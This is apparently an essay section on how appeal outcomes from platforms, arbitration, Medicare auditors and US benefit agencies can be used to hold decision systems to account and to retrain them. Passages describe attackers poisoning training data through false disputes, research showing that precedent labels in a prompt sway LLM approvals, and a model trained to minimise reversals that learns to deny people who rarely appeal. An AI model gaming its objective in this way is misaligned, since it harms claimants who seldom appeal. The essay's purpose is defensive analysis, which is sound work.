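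Bulk complaints to the Centre have often succeeded. In March 2026 a non-profit group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts around a football match, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 disputes it had reviewed by the time of its report. These results come from the organisation that earns the fees, so they are not a full answer to the critics. A regulator could ask an independent expert to decide a random sample of the cases again.

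Platforms may limit the cost most effectively by telling few people about the bodies. The network describes a platform that, after rejecting an internal appeal, shows only a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". Users must then follow a second link to reach the Commission's website. Pinterest, which has fewer users than the other platforms, produced eight eligible disputes in about seven months. Poor design could explain these cases just as well as a plan to save money, but the fees give platforms no reason to improve the design.

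The European Commission has been studying these problems. Tar (2026) reported in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* that the Commission's study would examine cost structures, data sharing and the admissibility of complaints. The published *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* describes how the system works in practice and outlines possible measures. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked the public for evidence for a wider evaluation of the Act, which will cover the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

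### When the fee becomes the threat

Many American companies use standard contracts that send disputes with customers and workers to a private arbitrator and forbid group lawsuits. To get courts to accept these terms, companies often agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees. They expected few cases, since hardly anyone will arbitrate alone over a small sum.

Around 2018, law firms began filing thousands of individual claims at once, a tactic known as mass arbitration. In 2019 one firm filed claims for more than 6,000 couriers who said the delivery company DoorDash had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. DoorDash's share of the opening fees was $1,900 per courier, or nearly $12 million, due before an arbitrator had looked at any case, and it refused to pay. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge ordered the company to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers and noted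 the irony that it now preferred the kind of group lawsuit it had denied its workers.

The most that a company should pay to settle such a claim, leaving aside its lawyers' costs, is

chance of losing × size of the award + arbitration fee

For a claim worth $300, that gives:

| Chance that the claim succeeds | With a $1,900 fee | With a $100 fee |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $1,900 | $100 |
| 20% | $1,960 | $160 |
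| 80% | $2,140 | $340 |

With the higher fee, a strong claim is worth only 13% more than a hopeless one, so a law firm gains more from finding additional clients than from checking their cases. With the lower fee, a strong claim is worth more than three times as much as a hopeless one. Article 21 fees are closer to the lower figure, at least at Appeals Centre Europe, and a platform can't be forced to carry out a ruling. A law firm therefore has much less to gain from threatening a platform with thousands of cases.

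Mass arbitration cost companies a great deal of money, but it is hard to find a case in which the fees alone led a company to change the practice that people complained about. In 2019 Uber disclosed that it would pay between $146 million and $170 million to settle with most of the roughly 60,000 drivers who had filed claims or planned to, but it continued to treat its drivers as contractors. The most visible change was to the procedure for complaining. Amazon faced about 75,000 claims over recordings by its Alexa devices, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue.

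The arbitration organisations then rewrote their rules. Since January 2024 the American Arbitration Association, the largest of them, has charged a flat $11,250 to open a mass consumer case, of which the company pays $8,125. It charges further fees only if the claims proceed. Lawyers must also affirm that each claim's details are true to the best of their knowledge, and a preliminary arbitrator can settle disputes over whether filings meet the requirements. These changes reduce the pressure on companies to pay for hopeless claims, but also make it cheaper to resist good ones.

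Courts have set limits for both sides. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Samsung did not have to pay the more than $4 million in fees for about 35,000 claims, partly because the claimants hadn't produced evidence that they had arbitration agreements with the company. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), another appeals court rejected new rules that Ticketmaster had imposed on its customers, under which a few test cases could decide the claims of people who had no chance to take part in them.

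### Taking back the auditor's commission

Medicare tried charging the decision-maker more directly. It pays private firms, called recovery auditors, to find payments to hospitals and doctors that it should not have made. The auditors find some of these payments with software that checks billing data, and others by having staff read medical records. Under the first nationwide contracts, they kept a commission of roughly 9% to 12.5% of the money they recovered. If a hospital won at any stage of appeal, the auditor had to return its commission.

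This seems to give the auditor a reason to be careful, but it only takes back a gain. Suppose an auditor earns $500 for rejecting a $5,000 hospital bill and spends $100 on the review. The bill was in fact correct, so the hospital will win if it appeals. If a is the chance that it does, the auditor's expected profit from the wrong decision is

$500 × (1 − a) − $100

The auditor loses money on wrong decisions, on average, only if hospitals appeal more than 80% of them. If hospitals appeal half, the auditor makes an average of $150 on each. A further $500 penalty for each reversal would lower the cut-off to 40%, and the auditor would then lose an average of $100 on each wrong decision if hospitals appealed half.

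The refund rule did not prevent a flood of appeals. Appeals reaching Medicare's judges rose from 41,733 in 2010 to 432,534 in 2014, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Hospital appeals, many of them about the auditors' decisions, contributed heavily to the increase. The auditors returned their commissions on decisions that were overturned, but didn't pay for the judges' time or the hospitals' lawyers.

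The auditors' decisions changed sharply when Medicare took the most disputed cases away from them. Many disputes were about short hospital stays, where an auditor accepted that the patient needed treatment but not that she had to be admitted. From October 2013 Medicare stopped the auditors from reviewing most of these admissions. The overpayments they collected fell from about $3.7 billion in 2013 to about $0.4 billion in 2015. Gaps between contracts contributed to the fall, but the refund rule can't explain it because it was in force throughout.

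Medicare then made the contracts stricter. Under the contracts awarded in 2016, an auditor is paid its commission only after the second stage of appeal is over, and must keep its overturn rate at the first stage below 10%. An auditor that makes many mistakes can now lose future work as well as individual commissions. Medicare introduced these terms alongside limits on how many records an auditor could demand, so the effect of the terms alone is hard to isolate.

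In 2015 MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended basing part of each auditor's commission rate on its overturn rate. Suppose an auditor recovers $10 million and earns a 10% commission, or $1 million. If a high overturn rate reduced its commission to 8%, it would lose $200,000, because the lower rate would apply to all the money it recovered, including money from decisions that no hospital had appealed. A fee per appeal wouldn't apply to those decisions. But the auditor could also protect its rate by choosing hospitals that seldom appeal, so Medicare would need to check a random sample of the unappealed decisions.

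## Can appeal outcomes be used to retrain the system?

Fees and penalties give an organisation a reason to make fewer mistakes, but it also has to find out which mistakes it makes. Every successful appeal gives it an example. Suppose a platform's reviewer decides that a breast-cancer photograph isn't pornography. The platform could act on that decision in five ways:

| What the platform changes | Result | What it needs |
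|---|---|---|
| The one case | Restores the photograph | The reviewer's decision |
| All similar cases | Restores every copy | A way to find the copies |
| The threshold | Removes only posts with a higher nudity score | Error rates for posts near the threshold |
| The rule | Allows medical images | The reasons for many reversals, and authority to change the rule |
| The training data | Adds a corrected example for the classifier | A reliable label, and data that include what the reviewer relied on |

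Changes lower in the table generally affect more decisions, so a reviewer's mistake also does more damage there.

### Correcting every copy

Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a "bank" of forbidden images, and its software removed any Facebook post that matched. According to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's content decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. But Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, so its reviewers corrected the same mistake about 210 times.

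Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes the company's response, which includes automated alerts that detect sudden rises in appeals against banked images. Some teams also use an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a few successful appeals so that someone can recheck it. If it had tripped after five successes, Meta would have stopped removing the cartoon after five or six appeals.

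The circuit breaker works only if somebody appeals. Meta has not said how many wrongful removals these tools have prevented. It also declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the numbers could confuse people without more context.

### Changing the threshold, the rule or the training data

Appeal outcomes can suggest that a threshold is wrong, but a platform can't tell from them where it should be. Suppose a platform removes posts with a nudity score above 80, and 10,000 of the removed posts scored between 80 and 85. Users appeal 500 of these removals and win 300. This 60% overturn rate makes the threshold look far too low, but if those 300 were the only mistakes, raising the threshold to 85 would also restore 9,700 posts that break the rules. The platform needs to check a random sample of the 10,000 before deciding whether to raise it.

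Some faults have nothing to do with the threshold. Adjusting a score would not have fixed Robodebt, because the agency was using the wrong method to calculate income. To notice a fault like that, managers need a record of why reviewers overturned each decision, because the outcome alone is little help.

The reason also determines whether a case is suitable training data. The Robodebt software had only the woman's annual income of 26,000 dollars, while the reviewer had her payslips. If the agency added her annual figure to the training data with the label "no debt", the software might also clear a man who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and did owe money. The agency would have to collect fortnightly earnings before the software could tell the two cases apart.

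Other reversals don't show whether the software judged the case correctly. Reddit moderators lifted some bans because the user apologised, and 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings were default decisions. An organisation should retrain the software only on reversals in which it had the relevant facts and misjudged them.

### Using past appeals as precedents

A language model can also use past decisions without retraining if the organisation includes them in its prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that adapts to new policies only through updates to a library of past cases. An organisation could correct such a system within minutes of a successful appeal, but a wrong decision in the library would affect new cases just as quickly.

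Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how much these records matter. They gave language models a policy, a request such as a refund claim, and three past cases nearly identical to the request. They chose close calls, which one of the models approved on some tries and refused on others. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points. For one request to refund a computer game, the model went from approving none of six tries to approving all six.

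The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases came without recorded decisions, one model approved new requests 26 percentage points less often after being given cases that deserved approval than after being given cases that deserved refusal. This may be because a new request looks weaker beside a stronger one. Even when the cases that deserved approval came with the correct decisions, the model approved 44% of new requests, compared with 55% when it was given no past cases. So an insurer that fills its library with successful appeals could make its software stricter in doubtful cases.

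When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the recorded decisions shifted approvals by 9 points instead of 43. An organisation with a varied library of past cases may therefore see smaller effects.

Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each past case again before using it. When they reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random, new decisions shifted by about 18 points without this check and by under 10 points with it. But the checking model also made mistakes, and the check fell short of the target on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counted those mistakes.

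### Selective labels

Training data have selective labels when they contain the right answer only for cases that someone chose to check. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if a judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical researchers had already studied a version of it, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already seem ill, they will misjudge how accurate their first test is.

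In an appeal system, the people affected choose which decisions get checked. Suppose an agency wrongly denies benefits to 200 city residents and 200 rural residents. Half of the city residents appeal, because there is a free advice centre nearby, but only 5% of the rural residents do. All the appeals succeed. The training data then contain 100 corrections for city residents and ten for rural residents, so a model trained on them will predict wrongful denials ten times as often for city residents.

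The usual remedy is to weight each correction by the inverse of its chance of reaching a reviewer:

weight = 1 / chance that a wrongly denied person appeals

| | City residents | Rural residents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of an appeal | 50% | 5% |
| Corrections in the data | 100 | 10 |
| Weight of each correction | 2 | 20 |
| Weighted total | 200 | 200 |

The weights restore the true totals only because we know how many people the agency wrongly denied. The agency doesn't know this and can see only what share of all the people it denied have appealed. Suppose it denied 2,000 people in each area, and that 10% of the rightly denied city residents and 5% of the rightly denied rural residents also appealed. The agency would see an appeal rate of 14% in the city and 5% in the countryside. If it used those rates as weights, it would estimate 714 wrongful denials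 in the city and 200 in the countryside.

The city estimate is too high because people with good cases were more likely to appeal. In Shavell's theory, this makes appeals a cheap way to find mistakes, but it also makes them poor training data. The exact results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assume that labels are missing at random after accounting for what is in the records. For appeals, this would mean that among people whose files look the same, those who appeal are no more likely to be right than those who don't. A woman with payslips at home breaks that assumption because her evidence isn't in her file. Ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

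Weighting can't help if nobody in a group appeals, for instance because the agency sent their letters to old addresses, since there are then no corrections to multiply. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is rarely reasonable to assume every case has some chance of getting a label. Very low appeal rates are a problem too, even when the agency knows them exactly, because the number of appeals varies by chance. There could easily be anywhere from four to 16 rural appeals instead of ten, which would put the weighted total between 80 and 320.

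Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for evaluating a model without guessing the missing answers. Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to two loan officers. One approves 90 out of 100 and the other approves 70. The bank can have a model remove the 20 riskiest of the lenient officer's 90 loans, then compare the unpaid loans among the remaining 70 with those of the strict officer. This works because people differ in how lenient they are. Software usually applies one threshold to everyone, so an organisation would have to vary the threshold at random to make a similar comparison.

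### Appeals teach leniency

As Shavell noted, claimants don't challenge awards that are too high. The appeals body for US disability benefits receives a few appeals against favourable decisions, but *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that these appellants usually want the decision to name a different medical condition.

A model trained only on appeals therefore gets many examples of wrongful denials and almost none of wrongful approvals. In the earlier insurer example, 64% of the appealed refusals were mistakes, but only 10% of all refusals were, so a model trained on the appeals would overestimate how often refusals are wrong. If the insurer then approved more requests, appeals would fall and managers might think the model had improved, even if it was approving treatment that patients didn't need.

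Some organisations have other data that can correct this. A lender finds out when a borrower it approved doesn't repay. A platform in the EU also receives complaints about posts it left up, though only from people who saw and reported them. A benefits agency has to check some approvals itself.

### Denying the people who won't appeal

Retraining can do harm even without false labels if the organisation's goal is to reduce reversals. Imagine that a city and a rural area have equally strong applicants, and the agency's budget forces it to deny 100 of them. One denial in five is wrong in either area. As before, half of the wrongly denied city residents appeal and win, compared with 5% of the rural residents:

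| City residents denied | Rural residents denied | Wrongful denials | Expected reversals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 1 |

The agency can cut reversals by more than 80% by moving all the denials to the countryside, where people seldom appeal, without making any decision more accurate. A model trained to avoid reversals could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Removing addresses from the data might not prevent it, because an applicant's language or employer could reveal roughly where they live. The agency should instead train the model to avoid mistakes found in random audits, and watch for rising denial rates among people who seldom appeal.

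### False lessons from organised appellants

Anyone who can influence the training data can influence the model. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common attack of this kind that Google's anti-abuse staff saw was "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the line between what a classifier accepts and rejects. A decade earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter useless. Modern systems differ from that filter, so the 1% figure may not apply to them.

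Appeals are harder to exploit than spam reports because an attacker normally has to win before the organisation records a correction. But an attacker can sometimes win with a bad case. Suppose a credit repair firm disputes 10,000 late payments that really happened, and lenders miss the deadline to respond to 5% of the disputes, so the credit bureau deletes 500 accurate entries. If honest consumers get 100 false late payments removed in the same period, five-sixths of the recorded corrections are wrong. Software trained on these corrections to spot likely errors would learn mainly from the firm's false disputes.

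Leaving out default decisions would remove all 500 false labels. The bureau could also cap the number of corrections it counts from any one source. A cap of ten per firm or person would cut the firm's share from 83% to 9%, as long as the firm couldn't pose as its customers. But a cap would also reduce the influence of a legal aid group that had found a real fault affecting 500 clients, so somebody should investigate large groups of successful appeals before the software discounts them.

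A second reviewer can catch appeals that succeeded because the first reviewer was careless. Suppose the insurer's reviewers grant all 800 good appeals and 45 of the 450 weak ones. If a second reviewer doesn't know the first decision and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, they would approve only four or five of the 45 wrongly granted appeals. Checking all 845 cases at 20 minutes each takes 282 hours. If the second reviewer disagrees with the first, the patient should keep her treatment, but the insurer shouldn't train on her case.

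Random audits address the selection problem because the organisation sets each case's chance of selection and so knows how much weight to give it. If the benefits agency audited 10% of its 2,000 denials in each area, it would find about 20 mistakes per area and give each mistake a weight of ten. The 400 audits would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. The agency should also audit approvals, to correct the push towards leniency.

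### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best test of whether reviewing decisions improves them comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where people rather than software made the decisions. The Board hears veterans' appeals, mostly about disability compensation. Its quality review programme picked 5% of cases at random, and experienced lawyers checked the draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the error before issuing the decision.

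The Board picked cases for quality review at random, so researchers could compare them fairly with the rest. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, found that veterans were just as likely to appeal reviewed decisions as unreviewed ones, and the court above the Board was just as likely to send them back. The researchers had data on more than 500,000 cases, so a small sample can't explain the result.

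The reviewers identified inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did for the same decisions, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of errors, the court reversed or returned about three-quarters of them. That share overstates how many decisions were faulty, since veterans choose which ones to appeal, but it is hard to reconcile with the 91% to 95% accuracy that the Board reported to Congress.

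Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) conclude that the programme likely failed by design, because the Board wanted a high accuracy figure and finding more errors would have lowered it. Ames, the former head of the review office, told Stanford News that his lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". Software trained on the lawyers' verdicts would have learned that nearly every decision was fine.

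Several years later, the Board still knew little about what worked. Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the court had returned about 80% of appealed decisions over the previous three years (Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*). The Board sent judges memos about individual errors and circulated a monthly digest, but judges could ignore the memos and the Board didn't monitor whether they corrected the errors. It also hadn't fully analysed why the court kept returning cases.

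### Social Security's feedback to judges

The US Social Security Administration collected more useful information. Its Appeals Council reviews judges' decisions on disability claims and can send a case back for a new decision. Council members had noticed that the reasons for sending cases back barely changed from year to year, so the judges weren't learning much from individual cases returned to them.

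In 2008 the Council began recording its findings as structured data. For each case, its staff answer questions from a bank of more than 500 to check whether the judge followed the steps the policy requires. By 2012 the Council had identified 170 types of error. A program called "How MI Doing" lets judges compare their performance with their colleagues', and the Council began linking it to short training modules on the errors each judge had made.

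The Council also used heat maps, which colour a table by how often each problem occurs, to find errors that nearly all judges made. Such errors suggested that a policy was unclear, so the agency could rewrite the policy instead of retraining everyone. Since appeals covered mainly denials, the Council's staff also reviewed about 3,500 to 7,100 randomly chosen cases a year, most of them decisions in the claimant's favour.

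The results looked good at first:

| Financial year | Share of Council decisions that sent a case back to a judge | Cases courts sent back, as a share of new court cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 21.8% | 49.5% |
| 2011 | 21.2% | 43.7% |
| 2012 | 18.6% | 40.4% |
| 2013 | 17.1% | 37.2% |
| 2014 | 14.3% | 47.4% |

The Council itself makes the decisions in the middle column, so it could lower that figure by becoming harder to persuade. The courts are a more independent check, and most of the improvement in their rate disappeared in 2014. The programme had no comparison group of judges who didn't get the feedback, and the agency also limited some judges' caseloads in these years. Ray, who wrote the account with Lubbers, played a central part in the programme. The feedback may well have helped, but these figures can't show how much.

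The Council's staff later developed Insight, software that flags possible errors in judges' decisions, according to the agency's inspector general (SSA OIG, 2019). This is a cautious way to use information from appeals, because a person still has to decide whether the flagged decision is wrong.

### Measuring whether retraining works

Nobody seems to have published data on how a working system's error rate changed after an organisation retrained it on appeals. The veterans' study tested memos to judges, and Social Security trained people rather than software. Judges can ignore a memo, but a software update affects every later decision at once, including some that the old version would have got right.

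Comparing overturn rates before and after an update wouldn't show whether it improved the system, because the update may change who gets denied and therefore who appeals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data available for an evaluation come from the same decision system the organisation wants to improve.

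An organisation could instead assign new cases at random to the old or the retrained version, then audit a random sample of approvals and denials from each. If the old version got 10% of decisions wrong and the new one 8%, the organisation would need to audit about 3,200 decisions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes per decision, the 6,400 or so audits would take about 2,100 hours, or 16 months of work for one reviewer.
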